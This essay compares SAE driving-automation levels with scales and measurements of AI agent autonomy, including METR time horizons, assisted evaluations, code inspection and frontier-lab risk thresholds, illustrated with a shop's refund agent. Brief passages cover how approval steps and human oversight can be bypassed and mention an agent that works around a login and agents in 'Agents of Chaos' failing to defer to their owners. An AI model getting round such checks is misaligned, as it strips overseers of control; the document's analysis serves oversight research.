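It isn't a score for safety either, and the 2026 edition states that it is "not a safety standard". Evidence on safety has to come from elsewhere, such as crash records. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's driverless taxis at level 4 and describes level 5 as hard to achieve. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, which found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The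 institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

The result is good evidence that driverless taxis can be safer than human drivers where Waymo runs them. It doesn't apply to other companies' level 4 cars, or to Waymo's cars on roads they weren't designed for.

SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make them category names rather than ranks. But in its explanation, SAE denies only that a higher level is better, more sophisticated or due to arrive later. The levels clearly do have an order, though only in how much they involve the human. From 0 to 4, each level gives the system more of the driving or the fallback, and level 5 removes the limits on where the system can do this.

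SAE also describes the levels as technical and not legal. Laws such as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act assign responsibility in their own terms.

### The handover at level 3

At level 3, people can stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again within seconds. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews criticisms of the standard and cites Inagaki and Sheridan, who argue that level 3 poorly reflects the driver's actual authority and involvement.

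Comparing two cars brings out the problem. Both ask the driver to take over. Car A switches its automation off after a fixed number of seconds, whether or not the driver has responded. Car B keeps driving until the driver has taken the wheel, and brings itself to a stop if nobody does. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time and *a* the benefit when that happens. Let *b* be the benefit of a stop the car makes by itself, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody is driving. The expected values are

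$$V_A = pa - (1-p)c, \qquad V_B = pa + (1-p)b$$

and the difference between them is

$$V_B - V_A = (1-p)(b+c).$$

Car B does better if the driver might not respond and a controlled stop is better than having nobody in control. The calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often in both cars. Drivers who know their car will stop anyway may respond less often, which would reduce car B's advantage. But *c* can include deaths, so car B would probably still do better.

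The definition of level 3 allows car A. Car B's level is less obvious and has changed over time. In SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary table of the first edition, level 4 included cars like B, which keep driving "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately to a request to intervene". SAE later defined level 4 as needing no human response at all, which seemed to leave a gap between a car that relies on its driver and one that never asks the driver to intervene.

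The usual reply is that there is no gap, because a level 3 system that always reaches a safe stop unaided is by definition level 4, as Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on automated vehicle safety, points out. The 2021 edition of SAE's levels supports this with the example of a passenger asleep on a motorway who can safely ignore an alert. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 among that edition's main changes.

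This settles how to classify car B, but it doesn't make car A safer. SAE describes a backstop for drivers who ignore a request, in which the vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its own lane and turns on its hazard lights. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and leaves it outside the levels. A level 3 car may or may not have one, and a buyer can't tell from the level number, so anyone assessing a level 3 system should ask what happens if the person doesn't respond.

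Level 4 cars can still require awkward handovers. Safe Autonomy describes a hypothetical level 4 car that pulls over every kilometre and needs its driver to bring it back up to speed before the automation can resume. This car would meet the definition of level 4, but it is not very safe for a car to wait in the breakdown lane until its driver wakes up.

### A ladder with things left out

The driving levels are numbered from 0 to 5, which makes them look like a ranking with the driverless car at the top. Kim and colleagues summarise an argument by Stayton and Stilgoe that the scale implies linear progress, in which machines take over human tasks one by one and more automation is always better. They add that the scale neglects the environments, infrastructure and ways of use that automation depends on.

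SAE rejects the idea that a higher level is better on page 36 of its standard, but numbering the six levels in order still suggests a ranking. Kim and colleagues found that people continue to treat the levels as an order of merit. Some suppliers advertise hands-off driver assistance as "Level 2+", which suggests that it is nearly level 3, even though the driver of any level 2 system still has to watch the road. SAE forbids fractional levels for this reason.

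The SAE levels partly account for infrastructure, since operating conditions can include lane markings and roadside barriers. But the airport shuttle reached level 4 largely because its track is walled off, and level 4 still counts as a property of the shuttle. Two driverless services at the same level may differ greatly in how much a city has done to make their routes easy.

A car's level may not show that it relies on remote staff. The 2021 edition separates remote driving, where a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, where the person only gives information or advice. For example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant checks the car's cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. The car still does all the driving, so it stays at level 4. If it relied on a remote person to perform the fallback, it would be level 3.

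The distinction is sensible, but level 4 covers both a car that needs advice once a month and one that needs it every few minutes. The second might need a large control room and could stop if its network connection failed. To compare the two, a city or an investor would need to know how often the cars request help and how long they wait for a response.

The SAE scale assigns roles only to the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. Pedestrians, cyclists and other road users appear only as things the user or the system must detect and respond to. That is reasonable in a scheme for dividing one driver's work, but it makes the level a poor basis for deciding whether to allow driverless cars on a crowded street.

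### Whether levels and names help the public

SAE wrote the standard for experts, but drivers come across its terms in news reports, advertisements and showrooms. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues in which 92% of European consumers believed that many brands already sold self-driving cars, although no level 3 car had yet reached the European market. This is strong evidence that consumers misunderstood what was on sale, but it doesn't show that the levels caused the misunderstanding.

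The evidence on product names is more direct. The same study found that names with "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. Kim and colleagues don't give the size of the effect, but it matters because such names are common. They cite a 2019 count in which four out of ten cars on the market had "pilot" in the name of a level 2 feature.

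In 2019, Seppelt and colleagues looked for better names for the levels. "No driving automation" and "full driving automation" worked acceptably, and people understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance". They found no best term for levels 2, 3 or 4, where a misunderstanding about who is watching the road is most likely to hurt someone.

Measuring public understanding is difficult too. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticises a survey that asked people to choose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and graded their answers against "the SAE definition of self-driving". SAE has no such definition. It lists "self-driving" among the terms to avoid because people use it for several different things, so low scores on such a test are weak evidence of what the public understands.

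Even specialists sometimes confuse the names of driving functions. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as level 1, but the function they describe keeps the car in the middle of its lane, which SAE calls lane centring. SAE leaves lane keeping assistance out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

Their own study held a workshop with seven experts and examined a selection of media coverage and owner's manuals. The sample was small and based entirely in Europe, but one finding is easy to check. The manuals for level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise used the makers' product names instead of the SAE levels. A buyer who learns what "level 2" means from an advertisement won't find the term in the car's manual.

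Several groups have proposed simpler terms. Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, describes systems by whether the driver's eyes must stay on the road and whether the hands may leave the wheel. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European consumers, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving. SAE International (2021) also uses simpler terms in a public chart that describes what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At level 2, that person must constantly supervise, and at level 3, they must drive when the feature requests it.

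"Eyes on, hands off" gives a driver a clearer idea of what to do in the next minute than "level 2" does. It also distinguishes level 2 systems that allow hands off the wheel from those that don't. "Eyes off" is less informative because it leaves unclear whether the driver may sleep, which is the practical difference between levels 3 and 4. Kim and colleagues suggest "manual", "assisted", "supervised" and "unsupervised", with a more detailed scheme underneath for experts. Level 3 doesn't fit these terms neatly either, because nobody supervises the system but somebody has to stay ready to take over.

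This evidence suggests that a short instruction saying what the person must do is a better label for the public than a level number. None of it shows whether telling drivers a system's level makes them use it more safely.

### Conditions and a fallback for the refund agent

Pairing a level with its operating conditions also works well for software agents. So far the shop has described what its refund agent does at each stage, but not which kinds of request it was designed to handle. The agent's developers could write the conditions and the fallback like this.

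| Operating condition | How the shop checks it | Fallback when it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| The order is in the shop's own records | The lookup finds exactly one match | Leave the request unpaid and pass it to staff |
| The current returns policy covers the product | The product is on the policy's list | Leave the request unpaid and pass it to staff |
| The money will go back to the original card | The payment system compares the two cards | Block the payment and pass the request to staff |
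| Requests about the product are at a normal level | A counter runs separately from the agent | Hold all requests about the product and alert the team leader |
| The order and payment systems are working | An automatic test runs every minute | Stop all payments and send new requests to staff |

The operating conditions matter even though staff approve every payment. An employee who sees a neat proposal for £38 cannot know that the agent was not designed for that kind of product, unless something checks and tells them.

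The managers' £50 limit isn't in the table. SAE would allow it there, since operating conditions can be set for business as well as technical reasons. But the limit is about permission, so the shop is better off keeping it in a separate list.

A fallback also needs a person and a deadline. For example, the employee on duty must pick up a held request within four working hours. This is easier for the shop than for a carmaker, because an unpaid refund can wait safely for hours rather than seconds, and the agent can reach its safe state alone. One exception is a payment that times out, because it is unclear whether the money has gone and the agent may pay twice if it tries again. The agent should freeze that request until somebody has checked the payment record.

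### Where the comparison with driving fails

The driving levels work because every car has the same driving task. SAE could list the task's six parts once and then ask who does each. There is no agreed list of parts for the work agents do. The shop divided a refund into four stages, but another shop might include checking for fraud or replying to a complaint afterwards. Both shops could truthfully report that their agent does the whole task, but they would mean different things.

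Many agents have tasks without clear limits. If the shop asked an agent to reduce complaints about late deliveries, it might email customers, hand out vouchers or propose a new courier. SAE leaves the choice of destination to the user, but this agent would choose many of its methods and part of its goal. Its developers couldn't list every situation it might meet. They could limit its tools and the kinds of action it may take, but that is weaker protection than knowing the system was designed for the situation it is in.

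Operating conditions also change with each new tool. A developer could add a voucher tool to the refund agent in an afternoon. None of the conditions in the table covers vouchers, and a fallback that stops all payments would not stop the agent from issuing them. The shop would have to rewrite the lists of conditions and fallbacks before switching the new tool on.

An agent may not notice that it has left its operating conditions. SAE expects level 3 and 4 features to detect their own limits and to refuse to operate outside them. A car can check its position against a map, but an agent has no equivalent reference for checking what a customer's message means, and a polite, well-written request from a fraudster may look ordinary. The checks in the table therefore rely, where possible, on records and counters rather than on the agent's judgement of whether a case is normal.

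Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. A parked car is usually less dangerous than a moving one, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both wrong. The fallback for that job would have to finish the transfer or undo it.

The driving levels also don't include a step for human approval. A car in traffic can't wait for permission before each turn, so the SAE levels specify who watches and who takes over. The refund agent can wait, so a scale for agents needs to include approval, as Sheridan and Verplank's did.

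## Measuring what the system can do without help

Operating conditions describe where an agent should work but don't measure how well it works there. The shop knows that its refund agent can handle a request from the customer's message to the payment by itself, but nobody has counted how often it pays the right amount. A technical grade needs a measurement like this, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Candidates include how predictable a system is, how many tasks it covers, how long those tasks would take a person and how much help it needs to get them right.

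### Predictability as a test of autonomy

Simmler and Frischknecht distinguish automation (who does what) from technical autonomy (how freely the machine does its share) and give each a five-level scale. Their automation scale shortens Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. The refund agent as built is at level 2 of that scale, where the machine acts once a person approves.

They found no existing scale of technical autonomy that suited them, so they drew four criteria from the literature and attached a yes-or-no question to each. The answers below for the refund agent assume it runs on a language model that nobody retrains during use.

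| Criterion | Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-transparency | Can an observer trace how the system gets from input to output? | No |
| Indetermination | Does the same input always lead to the same output? | No |
| Adaptability | Can the system learn from its experience? | No |
| Openness | Can the system add to its original input, for example from other systems? | Yes |

The levels add these properties one at a time. A simple calculator is at level 1 because anyone can trace its workings and it always gives the same answer to the same input. A level 2 program does too, but its operator can't fully follow how it weighs the inputs. At level 3 the same input can produce different outputs, at level 4 the system learns, and at level 5 it also collects data that nobody specified in advance.

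Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, and the scale includes five of them. The refund agent is hard to trace, variable and open, but it doesn't learn, and that combination isn't on the scale. Many agents built on language models have the same combination, since they can search the web or query other software while the model stays fixed from one job to the next. An assessor would have to put such an agent at level 3 and ignore its openness, or at level 5 and credit it with learning it doesn't do. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that yes-or-no answers simplify matters. Recording all four answers would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't produce a single number.

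The criteria also don't test how well a system does its job. One of the paper's examples of level 3 is a program with a deliberately added element of chance. A program that used chance in deciding refunds would therefore outrank one that applied the returns policy perfectly by fixed rules. This makes sense for a scale designed with responsibility in mind. The four questions would help a lawyer judge whether the shop could have foreseen a wrong payment, but they wouldn't help a manager judge whether the agent can handle refunds.

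### From one automated task to all of them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they adapted from the levels of driving automation, is closer to a scale of ability. It grades a system by how much of the work it can do and what that leaves to its "principal", the person or group that directs it.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
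| A.1: restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: full | All tasks | Nothing |

For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, full autonomy (A.5) means that the principal loses control. They consider it undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and it is reliably aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want it to pursue. They also hold that a system can reach a higher level only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. This trade-off follows from how they define autonomy. Shneiderman, who puts automation and human control on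 separate axes, would reject the trade-off.

Agents have no agreed list of tasks like SAE's list for driving, so the meaning of words such as "most" depends on how someone divides the work. Suppose an agent can look up orders and check the policy but can't work out sums or send money. It does two of the four tasks. If its developers split the lookup into finding the customer, finding the order and finding the product, the same agent does four of six tasks, which is most of them, and qualifies for A.3 without any improvement.

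The refund agent's grade depends on which column the assessor reads. The agent can do every part of a refund when its operating conditions hold, which suggests A.4, but staff make the critical decision each time, which suggests A.3.

The scale also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be before it counts as able to do a task. Whether an agent that gets nine refunds in ten right counts as able to do refunds depends on the success rate required, so an assessor needs a test with a pass mark. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers score for correctness.

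### Time horizons

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of what models can do alone, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long skilled people need for the task, not how long the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If *t*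 is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs, and the same curve shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to succeed more often. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 20 hours and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of five-hour tasks, 95% of tasks that take about one hour and 99% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

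In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

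A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a 27-hour horizon can't be compared with the 45-minute stretches of unsupervised work that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who can tell in advance which tasks the model will reliably complete could safely give it more independence on those tasks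 than the average suggests.

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in AI ability, even though hours look more precise than levels. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

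The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend too, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

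### From test tasks to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR warns that the human completion times it reports are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. It also warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

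The November update tried to cover more of this ground. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks and are getting better at work that is hard to score, but remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

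Two other comparisons support this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed for its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

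The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of measuring them, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The direction is more convincing because it agrees with Hong's results and METR's warnings. An assessor should probably treat a horizon as an upper estimate of what a model can do alone in a messy workplace, unless the work there resembles the test tasks.

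A long time horizon hardly matters for the refund agent. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, the agent's day is a task of a few minutes repeated 1,000 times, and every leading model has a horizon far longer than a few minutes. The shop needs to know how often the agent handles its own customers' requests correctly, and the main obstacles to that are ambiguous policies and dishonest customers rather than task length.

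### Reading the code

Testing an agent takes time, and it can cause damage if the agent's tools are real. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent without running it. They inspect its orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and controls what happens between calls to the model. They score the code on the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. They demonstrated the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for AI agents.

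An inspector reading the refund agent's code would find a function that sends money, which counts towards impact, and a rule that holds every payment until an employee approves it, which counts as oversight. Deleting that rule would raise the agent's measured autonomy under this method, even if no customer had yet received a wrong refund.

Feng and colleagues agree that inspection is cheap and safe enough to make a good preliminary check, but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact once the agent is running. Suppose the developers replaced the approval rule with an instruction telling the model to "ask a member of staff if you are unsure". Nobody could tell from reading that instruction whether the model would ask about one refund in ten or one in a thousand.

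Code inspection also can't show how well the agent performs or how staff behave. If the shop switches to a weaker model, the code may change by one line while the number of wrong refunds doubles. The approval rule looks the same whether employees study each refund or approve everything unread. Inspection can also miss a spending limit that is in the payment provider's settings rather than in the agent's code.

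### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent works through a set of tasks with a user available to help. The tester sets a success threshold *T* and increases the user's help round by round until the agent reaches it.

In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at level 5, where the user only observes. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives feedback and guidance, as at level 3, and so on down the scale. The user logs the help given in each round, and the level depends on the log from the round in which the agent passes.

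Suppose the shop tests a version of its refund agent on 1,000 past requests with known correct outcomes, and sets *T* at 95% correct. The results in this example are invented.

| Round | Help from staff | Correct | Wrong, out of 1,000 | Reaches 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 91% | 90 | No |
| 2 | Approving or rejecting each refund | 94% | 60 | No |
| 3 | Approvals, plus advice when the agent consults them | 97% | 30 | Yes |

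The agent passes in the third round, so it is at level 3. A benchmark would have reported only the 91%. The extra rounds show that the agent can pass when someone answers its questions but not with approvals alone, which is a finding the developers can act on.

The rounds are expensive, and an agent at level 1 would need all five. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then giving the agent less help if it passes and more if it fails. Another AI system can also play the user, which saves staff time.

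The threshold largely determines the grade. With a threshold of 90%, the same agent passes unaided and is at level 5. At 93% it is at level 4, and at 98% it would fall below level 3. A level from an assisted evaluation therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it, just as a driving level means little without its operating conditions. The shop should choose the threshold before seeing the results, preferably by deciding how many wrong refunds it can accept.

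With 1,000 test requests, the 94% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's true rate with approvals might be above 95%. The gap between level 3 and level 4 in this example could therefore be due to chance. The 91% and the 97% are far enough from the threshold for the shop to rely on them.

Feng and colleagues require the agent to reach *T* on every main task, which is stricter than reaching it on average. If the shop treated faulty goods and changes of mind as separate tasks, the agent could average 97% with consultation and still fail on faulty goods. The agent's level would then drop for the whole job, although it might need close help with only one part. Giving each task its own level would avoid this.

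The result also depends on who helps. Wrong refunds fell from 90 in the first round to 60 in the second, so the employees' rejections corrected 30, assuming they rejected no correct ones. A more careful team might have corrected 50, and the same software would then have scored 96% and been at level 4. A tester who studies every request may be more careful than an employee at the end of a shift, so the shop should run the test with ordinary staff and an ordinary workload.

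The procedure also assumes that more help brings better results, which Feng and colleagues themselves doubt. They mention that on very complex tasks, a user's involvement could introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. On such a task, an agent that fails in one round might do worse in the next, and the tester would keep adding the help that was causing the failures. Testing at every level would reveal the problem, but the shortcut was meant to avoid that extra testing.

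### Help needed and help designed in

A more basic difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, which developers can choose freely, but their test finds the least help the agent needs to reach a threshold. How much help it needs depends on how capable it is.

With no employee to approve its payments in the first round, the refund agent would have waited forever and scored zero. To get the 91%, the developers first had to remove the approval step, the part of the design that makes the agent less autonomous.

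The test can place an agent above or below the level at which it actually operates. With a threshold of 90%, it puts the refund agent at level 5, although in the shop the agent can't spend any money without approval. A rival shop's agent might also get 91% right alone and 97% right with consultation, but have no approval step and never consult anyone. With a threshold of 95%, the test would put that agent at level 3, where a user should be giving regular guidance, even though it works unsupervised and sends out 90 wrong refunds in every 1,000.

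The second mistake is worse, because someone who sees "level 3" on the rival's agent would expect a person to be involved, when the result means only that a person *should* be. Feng and colleagues want evaluations to support certificates that cap the autonomy at which an agent may operate. Setting that cap requires evidence of the most independence an agent will show in use, and measuring the least help an agent needs doesn't provide it.

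Feng and colleagues come closer to their own definition in another sentence of the same paper, where they propose measuring the involvement "requested by an agent". How often an agent asks depends on its design as well as its ability, and a log of ordinary use would record it. Lassiter and Bent list a simple measure of this kind, the human intervention rate:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

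Here *N* is the number of tasks, and $h_i$ is 1 if a supervisor stepped in on task *i* and 0 if not. Stepping in includes approving, reversing or correcting an action. The refund agent as built has a rate of 100% because staff approve every payment, while the rival's agent has a rate of zero. The measure separates the two agents that looked equal in the assisted evaluation. It would be even more useful if the shop counted routine approvals and corrections separately, since an approval that changes nothing counts the same as a reversed payment.

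Code inspection also fits the definition better than the assisted evaluation, because an approval step is part of the design and an inspector can find it. The assisted evaluation is still useful for testing how much help an agent needs, as long as nobody reports the result as its level of autonomy.

The shop's agent was designed for approval, which is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it needs consultation, which is level 3, to reach 95%. By the shop's own standard, the design gives the agent slightly too little help. The developers could let the agent ask staff questions, or show staff enough of each case to catch more mistakes when approving.

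### Autonomous ability as a risk threshold

AI developers also measure what their models can do alone to spot danger. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for abilities that would make a model much riskier. Developers test each new model for these abilities, and a model that crosses a threshold needs the stronger safeguards tied to it.

AI research is a common choice because a model that could do it without people might speed up the development of more capable models, perhaps faster than anyone could make them safe. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples of frameworks that considered whether a model could complete certain multi-step tasks alone, such as doing AI research or earning its own revenue. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work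 of an entry-level remote researcher. Companies often revise these policies, so it helps to check the date of a threshold's wording before comparing a model with it.

In these thresholds, autonomy means ability. A developer can't keep a model below a threshold by adding an approval step to its product, because someone who stole the model or used it inside the company could leave that step out.

Testing a model on research tasks is one way to see how close it is to such a threshold. Another is to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) took the second approach. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help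 other developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions.

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on whether a model can finish a task entirely alone. If one agent can earn money with no help and another fails at the same task unless its user clicks "approve" once, a pass-or-fail test would rate the first as a serious risk and the second as safe. But a user who wants the money will click, so in practice the two agents are about equally risky.

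The strength of this objection depends on who gives the approval. A criminal using an agent to run scams will approve every step, so requiring approval offers no protection. An honest employee might notice that an agent is about to do something harmful and refuse, so requiring even a single approval could prevent an accident. That protection disappears if the employee doesn't understand the action or has stopped reading the requests. The number of agents also matters. One approval per agent is a trivial obstacle for someone running one agent but a real one for someone trying to run 100,000, unless software can give the approvals.

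The objection largely doesn't apply to the acceleration measure. If researchers get twice as much done with AI, that figure includes all the work they did together, however many approvals the AI needed. But the measure can't distinguish an AI that works alone from one that makes people faster, and a company would need different safeguards for each.

For tests of a single model, assisted evaluation works better than a pass-or-fail result. An agent that scores 10% alone and 90% with one approval looks harmless in an unaided test, but a second round with assistance would reveal what it can do. When the concern is misuse, the tester should act as a willing accomplice would and grant every approval the agent requests.

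## Describing the role left to the user

Once developers know how much help an agent needs, they still have to decide what part its user will play. Lassiter and Bent sort scales of autonomy into those that rate the agent's performance, the AI's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues' scale rates the user's role, and each of its five levels describes an arrangement that a developer could build.

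### Five roles

| Level and user's role | Who plans | When the agent must stop | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | User | Before any action the user hasn't asked for or approved | Runs the whole job |
| 2: collaborator | User and agent | When the user takes over, or when its share of the work is blocked | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point |
| 3: consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | When it needs the user's knowledge or preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
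| 4: approver | Agent | At an obstacle it can't resolve, or before a consequential action | Can approve or reject, and can set beforehand what needs approval |
| 5: observer | Agent | Only when someone switches it off | Can read its logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user decides to begin with published reports, and the agent offers search terms and summaries. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user divides up the work, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over and finish the job.

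At level 3, the user may no longer be able to change the work directly. The agent asks which parts of the literature to explore, and the user can comment, pause the work or have a step redone, but the agent makes every change itself.

A level 4 agent contacts the user only about obstacles, such as a missing password, and about consequential actions. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report before writing up its findings, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A level 5 agent asks nothing of the user, who can only watch it or switch it off. If a website requires a login, the agent keeps trying or finds a way around the problem.

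### The refund agent at each level

The shop's developers could build all five versions with the same model and the same access to orders, policies and payments. They would change only the software that connects the agent to the staff.

As operator, the employee opens a customer's message and decides what to check. The agent finds the order or works out the sum when asked, and sends money only when told to.

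As a collaborator, the employee works on a case together with the agent. If a sofa arrives damaged, the agent might look up the order and the policy while the employee phones the courier. The employee can change the sum or finish the case by hand.

When the employee acts as a consultant, the agent runs the case and asks the employee open questions, such as whether a parcel that arrived wet counts as faulty goods. The employee can tell the agent to recalculate the refund under a different rule, but cannot edit the amount or pay the customer directly from the screen.

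The employee as approver is the shop's present design. The agent settles on £38 and asks for a yes or no.

When the employee is an observer, the agent pays all 1,000 refunds on its own and the employee reads the log. If the employee notices that a wrong payment is about to go out, they can stop it only by switching off the agent, which also delays all the other customers' refunds.

### How far autonomy is a design choice

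Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. This exercise supports that claim, at least for a capable agent, which can work at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues add that a less capable agent can also run alone if its tasks are simple and well defined.

But the levels wouldn't all work equally well. In the invented test, the refund agent got three times as many refunds wrong when it worked alone as when it could ask staff for advice. The developers can choose any level, but the agent's ability affects how many mistakes reach customers.

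Some levels also depend on an ability that developers can't simply add. The refund agent's approval step is ordinary code, so it works however good the model is, but consultation requires the model to recognise that a case is unusual before it can ask about it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. If a developer gave such an agent a way to ask questions and called it level 3, it might still fail to ask when it mattered.

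That study grades its agents on Mirsky's scale, which runs from 0 to 5. It puts them at level 2 because level 3 requires an agent to recognize the limits of its competence and hand over to a person. Recognizing when to ask for help therefore raises an agent's grade on this scale, whereas Feng and colleagues' scale ranks agents higher the less they involve their users.

Users' preferences give designers another reason to separate the user's role from the agent's ability. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Most accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, and those who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Demanding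 tasks had the opposite effect. These are the views of volunteers at one company, but they suggest that many people would want a larger role than the agent's ability requires.

### Arrangements that don't fit

The shop's agent is at level 4 of 5, although it stops before every payment. Its autonomy would be low if judged by how often it stops, but Feng and colleagues' level depends on the kind of help the agent asks for, and a yes-or-no question leaves little to the user. If the developers adopted the managers' £50 limit, the agent would ask the user about 200 refunds a day instead of 1,000 and would still be at level 4.

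Cihon and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they scored agents from the agents' code. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval. The shop could avoid the problem by reporting the human intervention rate along with the level.

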